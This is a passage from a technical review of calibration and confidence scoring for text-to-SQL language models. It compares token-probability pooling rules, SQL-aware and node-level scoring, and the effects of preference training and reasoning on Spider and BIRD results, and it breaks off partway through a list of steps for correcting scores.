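An exact calculation would run each reordered query through the model and read its token probabilities. This is possible with open models, but the number of versions grows quickly. Four conditions can already be ordered in 24 ways. No list of merges covers every equivalent query. One correct query in the appendix uses a nested query to find patients with low albumin, while the reference query joins two tables. None of the steps would combine the probabilities of these two queries.

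### Results on Spider and BIRD

The study used 1,034 questions from Spider and 1,533 from BIRD. It took queries and their token probabilities from four models: GPT-3.5, DeepSeek 6.7B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder.

The researchers compared the token-based scores with seven that use only the model's output. Three measure how much several sampled queries agree in their results, in their text as represented by a language model, or in the tables, columns and values they use. For three others, the model states its confidence from 0 to 100 directly, after reasoning step by step, or after also seeing up to 1,000 rows of the query's result. For the last, the model judges the query true or false.

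Each cell below gives AUROC, then ECE. These are the results on Spider:

| Score | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.631 / 0.221 | 0.584 / 0.244 | 0.684 / 0.202 | 0.618 / 0.234 |
| Plain product | 0.681 / 0.194 | 0.630 / 0.200 | 0.772 / 0.172 | 0.705 / 0.196 |
| Schema-linked mean | 0.630 / 0.237 | 0.531 / 0.291 | 0.657 / 0.232 | 0.638 / 0.258 |
| Schema-linked product | 0.654 / 0.221 | 0.612 / 0.227 | 0.699 / 0.209 | 0.670 / 0.207 |
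| SQL-aware mean | 0.650 / 0.231 | 0.581 / 0.279 | 0.689 / 0.218 | 0.651 / 0.219 |
| SQL-aware product | 0.717 / 0.170 | 0.653 / 0.198 | 0.799 / 0.141 | 0.749 / 0.151 |
| Agreement of results | 0.659 / 0.191 | 0.633 / 0.200 | 0.718 / 0.172 | 0.683 / 0.190 |
| Agreement of text | 0.584 / 0.243 | 0.606 / 0.231 | 0.653 / 0.215 | 0.637 / 0.223 |
| Agreement of names and values | 0.600 / 0.230 | 0.617 / 0.223 | 0.673 / 0.201 | 0.658 / 0.208 |
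| Stated confidence | 0.555 / 0.260 | 0.560 / 0.253 | 0.561 / 0.254 | 0.549 / 0.260 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.581 / 0.249 | 0.606 / 0.231 | 0.572 / 0.245 | 0.554 / 0.251 |
| Stated after seeing the result | 0.587 / 0.235 | 0.609 / 0.230 | 0.611 / 0.228 | 0.593 / 0.233 |
| True/false check | 0.558 / 0.252 | 0.582 / 0.256 | 0.573 / 0.251 | 0.568 / 0.250 |

And these are the results on BIRD:

| Score | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 |
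|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.749 / 0.194 | 0.740 / 0.207 | 0.752 / 0.190 | 0.766 / 0.190 |
| Plain product | 0.724 / 0.282 | 0.678 / 0.273 | 0.724 / 0.240 | 0.723 / 0.251 |
| Schema-linked mean | 0.771 / 0.192 | 0.767 / 0.202 | 0.785 / 0.182 | 0.781 / 0.202 |
| Schema-linked product | 0.737 / 0.239 | 0.699 / 0.235 | 0.777 / 0.203 | 0.740 / 0.230 |
| SQL-aware mean | 0.791 / 0.122 | 0.779 / 0.111 | 0.831 / 0.100 | 0.799 / 0.110 |
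| SQL-aware product | 0.730 / 0.229 | 0.712 / 0.211 | 0.814 / 0.182 | 0.753 / 0.192 |
| Agreement of results | 0.674 / 0.271 | 0.665 / 0.283 | 0.763 / 0.207 | 0.712 / 0.261 |
| Agreement of text | 0.612 / 0.311 | 0.610 / 0.343 | 0.738 / 0.248 | 0.672 / 0.289 |
| Agreement of names and values | 0.645 / 0.300 | 0.632 / 0.305 | 0.741 / 0.233 | 0.701 / 0.271 |
| Stated confidence | 0.557 / 0.586 | 0.562 / 0.542 | 0.584 / 0.520 | 0.561 / 0.532 |
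| Stated after reasoning | 0.571 / 0.531 | 0.588 / 0.505 | 0.595 / 0.488 | 0.570 / 0.503 |
| Stated after seeing the result | 0.577 / 0.523 | 0.592 / 0.463 | 0.632 / 0.300 | 0.608 / 0.332 |
| True/false check | 0.558 / 0.481 | 0.567 / 0.444 | 0.595 / 0.425 | 0.565 / 0.432 |

An SQL-aware score had the highest AUROC with every model on both benchmarks. The best one used the product on Spider and the mean on BIRD. The SQL-aware steps raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 for the product on Spider and by 0.03 to 0.08 for the mean on BIRD. The choice of pooling rule mattered at least as much on Spider, where the product without these steps beat the mean with them for all four models.

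Keeping only names and values helped on BIRD but hurt the product on Spider. One likely reason is that the error can be in a keyword. A query that uses `SUM` where the question calls for `COUNT` may have all the right names.

The researchers also removed one step at a time from the SQL-aware mean on BIRD. The baseline matches GPT-3.5's result.

| Step removed | Change in AUROC | Change in ECE |
|---|---|---|
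| Dropping tokens | −5.7% | +4.2% |
| Merging letter case | −3.8% | +1.3% |
| Merging order | −1.2% | +1.1% |
| Merging equivalent expressions | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Merging synonyms | −0.5% | +0.3% |

The simplest step helped most, while the two that need probabilities of sequences the model didn't write added little. A team could leave those two out. But the steps don't contribute independently. With all the merges in place but no tokens dropped, the score falls to about 0.74, slightly below the plain mean's 0.749.

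The appendix also works through eight queries, five labelled correct and three wrong. The SQL-aware mean scores the correct query above the wrong one in all 15 pairs, compared with eight for the schema-linked mean and five for the plain mean. The researchers picked these queries to illustrate the method, so the result is weak evidence. Some of the labels also look doubtful. One query labelled correct, with an SQL-aware score of 0.98, requires the current year to be less than three years after 1993, so it now always returns zero.

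### How much of the result came from running the queries

The BIRD results above do not come from token probabilities alone. They include what Entezari Maleki and colleagues call execution grounding, which uses information from running each query. For two of the models, the appendix also gives AUROC on BIRD without it:

| Score | GPT-3.5, without | GPT-3.5, with | DeepSeek, without | DeepSeek, with |
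|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.630 | 0.749 | 0.597 | 0.740 |
| Plain product | 0.573 | 0.724 | 0.511 | 0.678 |
| SQL-aware mean | 0.681 | 0.791 | 0.638 | 0.779 |
| SQL-aware product | 0.597 | 0.730 | 0.563 | 0.712 |
| Agreement of results | 0.670 | 0.674 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Agreement of names and values | 0.640 | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.632 |

Grounding raised the AUROC of the SQL-aware mean more than the SQL-aware steps did. The gains are consistent with a rule that gives the lowest score to any query that fails to run. If a share f of the wrong queries fails to run, and these previously ranked like the other wrong queries, the rule raises AUROC to f + (1 − f) × the old AUROC. For GPT-3.5, the gains for all six token-based scores imply an f between 32% and 35%. On Spider, grounding added less than 0.01, which would mean that few of the wrong queries there failed to run.

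A model whose wrong queries nearly always run would gain much less from grounding. Richardson found that running GPT-4o-mini's queries on BIRD revealed nothing about correctness, and the mean logprob reached an AUROC of 0.669. Entezari Maleki and colleagues report 0.752 for the plain mean with the same model and grounding, but give no figure without grounding. The questions and sampling differed, but grounding may account for much of the gap. The SQL-aware mean's 0.831, the best result in their study, therefore measures token probabilities and execution together.

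This weakens Dave and colleagues' recommendation to prefer SQL-aware scoring when token probabilities are available and there is no time to run queries. The SQL-aware mean loses its grounding in that situation, and it then reached 0.638 with DeepSeek on BIRD. Checking whether sampled queries use the same names and values reached about the same score, 0.642, and also doesn't require running them.

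Their survey also describes a version that chooses the pooling rule based on the query's complexity. Each rule would need its own calibration, because raw scores from different rules can't be compared directly. A short query with a product of 0.50 may be more likely to be correct than a long one with a mean of 0.95.

### Why the studies disagree about the product

Without SQL-aware steps, the product beat the arithmetic mean on Spider in both studies, by 0.17 to 0.21 in the tests by Ramachandran and Sarawagi and by 0.05 to 0.09 in those by Entezari Maleki and colleagues. On BIRD, the product was better by 0.03 to 0.11 in the earlier study but worse by 0.03 to 0.06 in the later one. Three differences between the studies might explain the disagreement on BIRD.

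Entezari Maleki and colleagues favour query length as the explanation. About half of their Spider queries had at most 15 tokens, while 83% of their BIRD queries had more than 25, and each extra token lowers a product of token probabilities. Within BIRD, the SQL-aware product did best on simple questions, but the mean did better than it on harder ones. However, Ramachandran and Sarawagi used almost the same BIRD questions, and the product still did better than the mean. Length may explain why the mean does better on BIRD than on Spider in the later study, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about BIRD.

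In the earlier study, a second model usually scored the queries, while in the later one each model scored its own. This difference doesn't explain why the product does better on Spider. When Liu and colleagues used a small Llama model's probabilities for its own Spider queries, the product reached 0.712, against 0.613 for perplexity, which ranks queries the same way as the geometric mean. On BIRD, the product of a model's own probabilities reached 0.691 for the small Llama model and 0.665 for a larger one. Both are well above the 0.573 and 0.511 that Entezari Maleki and colleagues found before grounding, so the product of a model's own probabilities does not always fail on BIRD. However, Liu and colleagues removed queries with syntax errors and did not test a mean on BIRD.

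The earlier study appears to have mixed queries from a stronger and a weaker model, which may also have raised the product's AUROC on BIRD. Computing AUROC separately for each model would show whether it did.

**Rescaling.** Ramachandran and Sarawagi rescaled their scores before reporting ECE, but this kind of rescaling keeps the order of the queries, so it can't explain a difference in AUROC. It does have a large effect on ECE. These are their results with the smaller Llama model as the scorer:

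| | Raw ECE, Spider | Raw ECE, BIRD | Rescaled ECE, Spider | Rescaled ECE, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.682 | 0.310 | 0.102–0.110 | 0.077–0.083 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.064 | 0.460 | 0.135–0.141 | 0.067–0.076 |

Before rescaling, the mean looked far better than the product on Spider, while the product looked better on BIRD. This is the opposite of their order in the later study. The ranges cover two ways of rescaling, and the mean was slightly better on BIRD with both.

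Entezari Maleki and colleagues don't mention rescaling, but their ECE figures are surprisingly low for raw scores. The SQL-aware mean averages 0.91 across their eight worked examples. ECE is never smaller than the difference between the average score and accuracy, so if those examples were typical of GPT-3.5, an ECE of 0.122 would mean that at least 79% of its BIRD queries were correct, which is implausibly high for that model. Either the examples are atypical or the researchers adjusted the scores before calculating ECE. On Spider, the ECE of every token-based score is identical with and without grounding, although AUROC changes. Their AUROC results are therefore easier to compare with other studies than their ECE results.

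Statistical significance is also hard to judge. The length groups contain 9,639 Spider queries, about nine per question, and 7,214 BIRD queries, about five per question. Queries for the same question share its difficulties, so a test that treated them as independent would make small differences look more certain than they are.

The evidence favours the product for short queries like those in Spider. For queries like those in BIRD, a team should compute both and compare them on its own labelled data.

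### Scoring the parts of a query

Weighting tokens still gives one number for the whole query. *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL* (Hasson and Guo, 2025) instead estimates the chance of error at each node of the query's syntax tree. A parser builds this tree from the query, and each node stands for something like a column, a comparison or a whole clause.

Training and testing such a method requires a label for every node. Hasson and Guo obtain these by comparing the generated query's tree with that of the reference query:

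1. Mark every node in the generated tree as wrong.
2. Compare the two trees from the top down. If two parts mean the same, mark the whole part as correct. Otherwise, leave the node marked as wrong and compare all its children with those of the reference node.
3. Clear containers such as `SELECT`, `WHERE` and `=` if only their contents are wrong.
4. Look for each remaining wrong node anywhere in the reference tree, and mark it as correct if it has a match.

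The comparison treats `a > b` and `b < a` as the same and ignores differences in aliases. If the model writes `SELECT name FROM artists` when the table is called `artist`, the method marks the table name as wrong and `name` as correct. Without the last step, it would mark `name` as wrong too. Five of the researchers' 13 test cases depend on that step. An earlier method compared whole branches of the tree, so if the model chose `wage` instead of `salary` inside `SUM`, it also marked `SUM` and everything above it as wrong.

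These labels have two weaknesses. A missing `WHERE` clause doesn't get marked, because it has no node in the generated query. Nodes can also be marked wrong in a query that returns the right rows, if its structure differs from the reference. The low-albumin query described earlier would have several nodes marked wrong just because the reference uses a join.

Without access to the reference query, the classifier uses 72 features of each node, including its type and position, whether a name exists in the schema, how close a misspelled name is to a real one, and whether two compared values have compatible types. It turns these features into a probability of error using 100 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The features described come from the query and the schema, not from the question. For instance, they can show that a `LIKE` pattern contains percent signs,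 but not whether the user wanted first names.

OmniSQL-7B, an open model built for SQL, wrote the queries for the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. The classifier trained on 80% of the queries from each database and predicted errors in the rest. The baseline was the mean logprob of each node's tokens.

| Node type | Share of nodes | Share wrong | AUROC, classifier | AUROC, token logprobs |
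|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 13.1% | 0.765 | 0.491 |
| Identifier | 40.1% | 9.7% | 0.639 | 0.514 |
| Column | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.569 | 0.493 |
| Literal value | 6.0% | 10.4% | 0.696 | 0.424 |
| Table | 5.7% | 4.7% | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Table alias | 4.9% | 6.6% | 0.615 | 0.542 |

The overall result of 0.765 is higher than the result for any listed type, probably because some kinds of node are wrong much more often than others. The five listed types make up 72% of the nodes. Their error rates imply that about 24% of the remaining nodes are wrong, and these account for half of all errors. A classifier can therefore score well overall by recognising the kinds of node that are often wrong. It is much worse at telling which column is wrong, and no better than chance for tables.

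It also did worse on unfamiliar databases. When Hasson and Guo tested it on three BIRD databases after training on the other eight, AUROC fell to 0.695 overall and 0.455 for columns. Training instead on 67,901 queries from 453 synthetic databases gave 0.665 overall and 0.517 for columns.

Token logprobs were close to useless for finding wrong nodes, although they carry some information about whole queries. One reason may be that the probability often drops only at the first wrong token. After the model has chosen the wrong table, the matching alias and columns can have probabilities near 1, even though the labels mark those nodes as wrong too. The baseline also compares different kinds of node directly and doesn't combine the probabilities of equivalent spellings, so it tests plain logprobs from one model, not SQL-aware scoring of each part.

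### What locating the doubtful part adds

A reviewer who sees a score of 0.6 for a whole query knows to check it but not where to look. If the system can identify which condition is uncertain, the reviewer can start there, the model can rewrite only that part, or the system can ask the user a specific question, such as whether "Adam" must be the first name. Hasson and Guo suggest the first two uses but did not test them. Liu and colleagues also score individual clauses by how often each one recurs in other sampled queries.

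The evidence that locating errors helps people comes from general programming. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) cites a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which programmers benefited from highlights on code that probably needed changing. Those highlights came from corrections that people had already written, so they were far more accurate than a classifier with an AUROC of 0.57 for columns. For SQL, Ning and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations and diagrams had only limited effects on finding errors.

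Gros and Devanbu also label errors in a way that could suit SQL. GPT-4o attempted 1,775 programming problems and solved 822. For each failure, stronger models looked for the smallest change that made the program pass its tests, and the tokens they replaced counted as wrong. For SQL, this would mean finding the smallest edit that makes a query return the right rows. A correct query needs no edit, so its structure would not count as an error even if it were unusual. The researchers trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activity while that model read the code. The classifier's probabilities for whole lines had a Brier score about 20% lower than giving every line the average error rate.

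Missing parts of a query are hard to highlight because there is no text to mark, but token probabilities could help. In the earlier query that stopped after `FROM author`, the token that ends the query had a low probability, so a tool could mark that spot as a possible missing condition.

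## Where raw confidence is too high and where it is too low

A raw confidence score has not been corrected with labelled queries. It can be too high or too low, and changing only the pooling rule can switch it from one to the other.

### Opposite errors from the same tokens

Take a group of 40-token queries in which every token has a probability of 0.98, and suppose that 70% of these queries are correct.

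| Pooling rule | Score | Share correct | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Minimum or either mean | 0.98 | 0.70 | +0.28 |

Multiplying the token probabilities makes the model look badly under-confident, while the other rules for combining them make it look badly over-confident. Calling a model over-confident in its SQL therefore means little without naming the rule used.

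For any query, the four scores always come in the same order:

product ≤ minimum ≤ geometric mean ≤ arithmetic mean

The product of the token probabilities can't be above the smallest one, because multiplying by other probabilities can't raise it, and a mean can't be below the smallest one. On any set of queries, the differences between average score and accuracy follow the same order. If the product is too high on average, so are the other three scores, and if the arithmetic mean is too low on average, so are the others. When accuracy lies between the average product and the average arithmetic mean, whether confidence is too high or too low depends on which score is used.

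Neither error is surprising, because none of the four rules estimates the chance that a query is correct. If a model redrew each of the 40 tokens at 0.98 per token, it would change 0.8 of them on average, so even a score of 0.98 leaves a lot of uncertainty about the query as a whole.

Studies often publish ECE and accuracy without the signed gap. Those two numbers still limit how much of the error can lie in each direction:

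over-confident part of ECE ≤ 1 − accuracy

under-confident part of ECE ≤ accuracy

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so in a bin where 60% of the queries are correct, the mean score can be at most 0.40 too high or 0.60 too low. Adding up these limits over all the bins gives the two lines above.

In Ramachandran and Sarawagi's raw results on BIRD, the direction of the error reversed between the product of the token probabilities and their arithmetic mean. The product was too low by about 31 points, nearly the whole share of correct queries. Under-confidence cannot exceed that share, so it explains at most about 0.31 of the arithmetic mean's ECE of 0.460, and at least about 0.15 was over-confidence.

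### The first measurements found over-confidence

In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) made an early, broad measurement of calibration in models that turn language into programs. For SQL, they used Spider and the conversational dataset CoSQL, in which a user asks for data over several turns. They fine-tuned six existing models on examples from each dataset. The models were three sizes of T5, two sizes of BART and a version of T5 for code, with 60 million to 770 million parameters. For comparison, they trained models on two datasets of requests to a digital assistant, such as booking a flight.

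Most of their results concern single tokens. At each position, they gave the model the reference query up to that point, recorded the probability of its most likely next token, and checked whether that token matched the reference. All six models were substantially over-confident on both SQL datasets, but the same kinds of model were fairly well calibrated on the assistant requests. For the smallest T5, the expected calibration error was 0.076 on Spider and 0.013 on SMCalFlow, one of the assistant datasets.

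Little of the difference comes from Spider having far fewer training examples than SMCalFlow. When Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme trained the same model on 7,794 SMCalFlow requests, the number available for Spider, its ECE rose to just 0.024.

The way tokens are labeled may also explain some of the overconfidence. A check against the reference query marks every differing token as wrong, even when the difference is harmless. If a model gives a probability of 0.95 to a single quote where the reference has a double quote, the check records a confident error even though the query would return the right rows.

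To score a whole program, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme compared the minimum with the arithmetic mean. They ran this comparison on SMCalFlow and not on SQL:

| Model | ECE, minimum | ECE, mean |
|---|---|---|
| MISO, a model built for this kind of task | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| BART-large | 0.062 | 0.169 |
| T5-large | 0.083 | 0.180 |

For BART-large and T5-large, the mean gave scores that were far too high, so the researchers used the minimum for SQL as well.

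Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme used the minimum token probability as the confidence score and found that T5-base was over-confident on Spider in every bin, with both exact-match and test-suite labels. The gap between confidence and accuracy was much smaller with test-suite labels. They did not test the product of the token probabilities. The product is never higher than the minimum, so it might have been calibrated or even too low for the same queries.

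Calibration error was larger on harder queries. For T5-large, ECE on Spider's extra hard queries was about twice that on the easy ones, because confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. A small language model trained only on the training questions was used to measure how unfamiliar a request's wording was. On SMCalFlow, confidence and accuracy both fell as requests became less familiar. On Spider, confidence rose while accuracy drifted down.

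### Large models can be under-confident on the same benchmark

Liu and colleagues used the product as their raw score and got a different result, at least for one model. They tested T5-3B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on Spider, and Llama 3.1 8B, which received instructions but no examples. On BIRD they tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The test sets had 2,148 questions from Spider and 1,534 from BIRD.

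For each question, they generated 20 queries, ten by random sampling and ten by beam search, which keeps the most probable partial queries at every step. After removing queries with syntax errors, they chose the one with the highest product of token probabilities as the answer and used that product as its score. Choosing the most probable query gives higher scores than drawing a single query at random, so it counteracts under-confidence.

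| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Most that over-confidence can add | Most that under-confidence can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, Spider | 74% | 0.163 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Llama 8B, Spider | 74% | 0.416 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Llama 8B, BIRD | 36% | 0.172 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B, BIRD | 53% | 0.234 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The paper doesn't report whether these errors come from over-confidence or under-confidence. For Llama 8B on Spider, though, the table shows that over-confidence can account for at most 0.26 of the 0.416 error, so under-confidence must account for at least 0.15.

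The actual under-confident part must be larger than this minimum, because over-confidence could reach its limit of 0.26 only if every wrong query scored 1. No correct query could then score above a wrong one, so AUROC could not exceed 0.5, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.712. If under-confidence accounts for all of the error, the average score was about a third, although the model was right three times in four. Multiplying token probabilities can easily give a score that low, since a query of only 55 tokens at 0.98 each scores about a third.

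The corrected scores support this reading. After Platt scaling, every score for Llama 8B on Spider was at least 0.5, and the scores were close to calibrated overall, so about half of even the queries with the lowest raw products were probably correct.

It is less clear whether T5-3B is over-confident or under-confident. Its ECE was 0.1632 with both equal-width and equal-size bins. The two values would match if the model erred in the same direction in every bin, because each would then equal the gap between its average score and its accuracy. That suggests an average score of either 0.58 or 0.90. The higher figure seems more likely, since Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme found over-confidence in smaller T5 models fine-tuned on the same benchmark, but they used a different pooling rule.

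On BIRD, the limits allow either over-confidence or under-confidence for both Llama models, but under-confidence is the better guess for the 8B model. Its average confidence was about 0.19 if it was under-confident throughout, or 0.53 if it was over-confident throughout, compared with about a third on Spider. BIRD's queries are longer, which lowers the product of their token probabilities, so 0.19 is more plausible. The same calculation gives 0.30 or 0.77 for the 70B model, which has no Spider result for comparison.

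The two models on Spider were about equally accurate, but Llama's ECE was two and a half times that of T5. A likely reason is that T5 was fine-tuned to write queries in Spider's style, so it spread less probability over other ways of writing the same query. Llama was trained on SQL from many sources and was given no examples to narrow the choice. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* also found T5 better calibrated than Llama 3, and better than GPT-4 with examples in its prompt.

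Better raw calibration did not make T5's score better at spotting errors. Its AUROC was 0.720, almost the same as Llama's 0.712.

### Wrong queries that outrank correct ones

The appendix by Liu and colleagues gives individual queries with their scores after Platt scaling. Platt scaling normally keeps the queries in the same order, so a query with a higher scaled score also had a higher raw product.

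| Model and benchmark | A correct query | Score | A wrong query | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, Spider | Pilots of two aircraft, by age | 0.275 | Receipts with both cake and cookies | 0.611 |
| Llama 8B, Spider | Speed and power of a 1996 vehicle | 0.551 | Services that one customer used or that got a "good" rating | 0.654 |
| Llama 8B, BIRD | Number of majors in a college | 0.377 | County with the most closed schools | 0.461 |
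| Llama 70B, BIRD | A customer's segment at a given time | 0.443 | A user's most popular post | 0.686 |

The wrong query scored higher in every row. These pairs can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because the researchers chose queries whose scores improved most under a different method.

The score of 0.377 belongs to a simple and correct query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM major
WHERE college = 'college of humanities and social sciences'
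```

One query is not enough to show under-confidence, though this looks like a case of it. Llama 8B was right 36% of the time, and most of its corrected scores on BIRD were around 0.3, so a score of 0.377 was slightly higher than usual.

The 0.686 belongs to a query that a reader would probably accept:

```sql
SELECT title FROM posts WHERE ownerdisplayname = 'csgillespie'
ORDER BY viewcount DESC LIMIT 1
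```

Liu and colleagues do not explain why the query is wrong. The `posts` table may record the owner's name for only some posts, in which case the query should have looked the name up in a table of users. The error did not lower the probability much. Most corrected scores for this model fell between 0.4 and 0.7, so 0.686 was near the top.

The other three errors are easier to see, though all three queries have valid SQL syntax. The schools query lists every closed school instead of counting them by county. The receipts query matches a customer number in one table to the `id` of a product in another. The services query connects ratings to services through the customer, so one good rating makes every service that customer used count as good.

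### Why a model can be confident in a wrong query

A wrong query gets a high score when the model gives most of its probability to a wrong choice and the later tokens are easy to predict from that choice. Four kinds of mistake produce this pattern.

A model can misread the question in the same way nearly every time. For a Spider question about "the number of different series names and contents" in a table of television channels, BART-large counted the series names and listed the contents, while the reference query counts both. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme consider the model's reading valid, so the wording leaves doubt about what the user wants. The probabilities reflect that doubt only if the model divides them between the two readings. If it strongly favours one, even a large sample of its queries can agree on the wrong answer.

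The mistake can also be in a literal value, such as the text that a condition searches for. Suppose a user asks for orders from Germany and the database stores countries as two-letter codes. After writing `country = '`, the model may give `Germany` a probability of 0.97, because copying a word from the question is such a common pattern. The table contains `DE` instead, so the query finds no orders. Including sample rows in the prompt would probably lower that probability, since they would show the model the country codes.

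Some mistakes come from a convention that neither the question nor the schema states. If nine out of ten companies start their financial year in January and one starts in April, a model that gives January a probability of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated across all ten. But at the company that starts in April, every query about a financial year is wrong, and the model still gives January 0.9 each time. Good calibration on a public benchmark does not rule out this kind of error, because the benchmark result is an average over many databases, while a company queries only its own.

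A query can also use the right columns and calculate the wrong thing. Suppose one store sold 10 items and took back 1, and another sold 100 and took back 30. A user asks for the return rate:

```sql
SELECT AVG(returned * 1.0 / sold) FROM stores
SELECT SUM(returned) * 1.0 / SUM(sold) FROM stores
```

The first query averages the two stores' return rates and gives 20%. The second divides total returns by total sales and gives 28%. Both use the same table and two columns, so no name in either query looks doubtful. The model chooses between them when it writes `AVG` or `SUM`, and most of the tokens after that have probabilities near 1 either way.

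Mistakes like these are harder to detect than questions that a database cannot answer. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* tested a system that rejected queries with high entropy. The system was more likely to catch errors from irrelevant questions than incorrect queries for ordinary ones. A sales database has no obvious column for a question about the weather, but it has two for the question about the return rate, and both are right.

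### How preference training can raise confidence

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Developers usually then train it to produce answers that people prefer or that pass some test. This later training rewards different probabilities than next-token prediction does.

Suppose a kind of question has two readings. The first is right 60% of the time, and nothing in the prompt shows which one applies. Let p be the probability the model gives to the first reading.

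- In next-token training, the average loss is −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p). It is lowest at p = 0.6, which matches how often that reading is right.
- In training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p. It is highest at p = 1.

The second model always picks the more likely reading, which maximizes its accuracy, but it gives that reading a probability of 1 and is right only 60% of the time. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to the base model, so the overconfidence is weaker than in this example.

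*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2020 to 2024, including OpenAI's, as strong evidence that base models are usually calibrated for the next token. Next-token calibration is enough for a multiple-choice question, where one token is the whole answer, but not for a longer answer that can be worded in many ways.

Their own study tested longer answers from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence score. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Models with further training were not reliably calibrated.

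The proposed explanation is based on next-token training. If a model assigns 70% probability to one meaning but is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every text with that meaning. Training should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. For it to be easy, the model must be able to estimate internally, before it begins to write, which meaning it will end up expressing. This is much harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning that the model has not yet produced.

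Nakkiran and colleagues studied sampled answers to questions, so applying their results to the token probabilities of SQL is inference. Even if a base model were calibrated over meanings, the product of a query's token probabilities would be too low, because the probability of a meaning is split among the several texts that express it. Later training may concentrate that probability on one preferred style, which would raise the product towards the probability of the meaning without making the queries more accurate. If the training also concentrated probability on one reading of each question, the product could exceed the share of queries that are correct.

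The Llama models that Liu and colleagues tested had already been through this kind of further training, but the product of the 8B model's token probabilities was still much too low on Spider. Any increase from the training was too small to offset the reduction caused by long queries and alternative spellings.

### What happens when the model reasons first

When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of its SQL tokens depend on that reasoning as well as on the question q and the schema S. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates the uncertainty about a question before any reasoning from the uncertainty that remains once the model has followed one particular line of reasoning, r. For a query Q, the two are linked by

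Pr(Q | q, S) = Σ Pr(r | q, S) × Pr(Q | q, S, r)

where the sum covers every line of reasoning that the model might have written. Multiplying the probabilities of the SQL tokens gives only the last factor, for the one line of reasoning that the model did write.

Suppose a user asks for total revenue. In 60% of its attempts, the model reasons that pending orders count, and in the other 40% that they do not. Either way, it then writes a 40-token query with a probability of 0.999 per token, so the product of the token probabilities is 0.96. If pending orders do count, 40% of the attempts give a wrong query with a score of 0.96. The score is this high because it leaves out the reasoning, where all of the model's uncertainty was. Averaged over all lines of reasoning, the probability of the correct query would be about 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.58, close to the 60% of queries that are correct.

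*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tested this effect on classification tasks. The researchers let a model reason before choosing a label, then replaced the reasoning with text that led to a different label. The model switched to the new label and still gave it a probability extremely close to 1. They call this "extraction confidence" because the probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer rather than whether the answer is true.

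*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem with its planned measurement of how well token probabilities were calibrated against correct answers. When a model names its answer while reasoning, this strongly biases the probabilities of the final answer tokens, so the comparison no longer measured calibration as intended.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images with and without reasoning. Reasoning made token probabilities less well calibrated in most settings. One model's ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200 on a set of mathematical questions, though another's fell from 0.301 to 0.161 on photographs of pets. Reasoning also made agreement between several sampled answers better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. Token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest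 in 13 of 16 with it.

None of these experiments used SQL, but a query the model has already worked out in its reasoning resembles such a label, because the model mainly has to copy it. A product that was too low without reasoning could then become too high. In the example at the start, raising each token's probability from 0.98 to 0.999 would raise the product from 0.45 to 0.96. If reasoning also raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the signed gap would go from −0.25 to +0.16. If a developer had corrected the scores for under-confidence before turning reasoning on, that correction would now move them in the wrong direction.

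Reasoning before writing the query could also make token probabilities less useful for ranking queries by correctness. When the reasoning has settled every important choice, the products of token probabilities differ mostly because of query length and minor style choices. These differences may still be related to difficulty, but they no longer show where the model gave substantial probability to a different table or condition.

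Scoring the reasoning along with the answer might recover some of the lost information. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested this on math questions. Scores from the whole generated text had a lower ECE than scores from the answer alone for every combination of model and dataset, although some confidence intervals overlapped. The geometric mean often did better than the arithmetic mean.

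*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that confidence based on token probabilities became less well calibrated as a model's reasoning went on. The two findings are compatible because late tokens can have probabilities near 1 even when an early decision was wrong, while a score that covers the whole text also includes the tokens where the model made that decision.

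Reasoning can be worded in far more ways than a SQL query, so multiplying the probabilities of hundreds of reasoning tokens would give a score close to zero for almost every question. Averaging them would avoid that, but could hide one doubtful decision among many ordinary words. Either score requires a model that returns token probabilities for its reasoning.

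## Correcting the scores and testing them on new databases

Labelled queries show how far raw scores are too high or too low, and a simple curve can then correct them. If queries with a raw score of 0.2 turn out to be correct 69% of the time, the system can report 0.69 instead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect queries that the model has written, with their raw scores, and label each one correct or wrong.
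2. Set some of them aside for a final test. If the system will have to work on new databases, put every database entirely in one part or the other.
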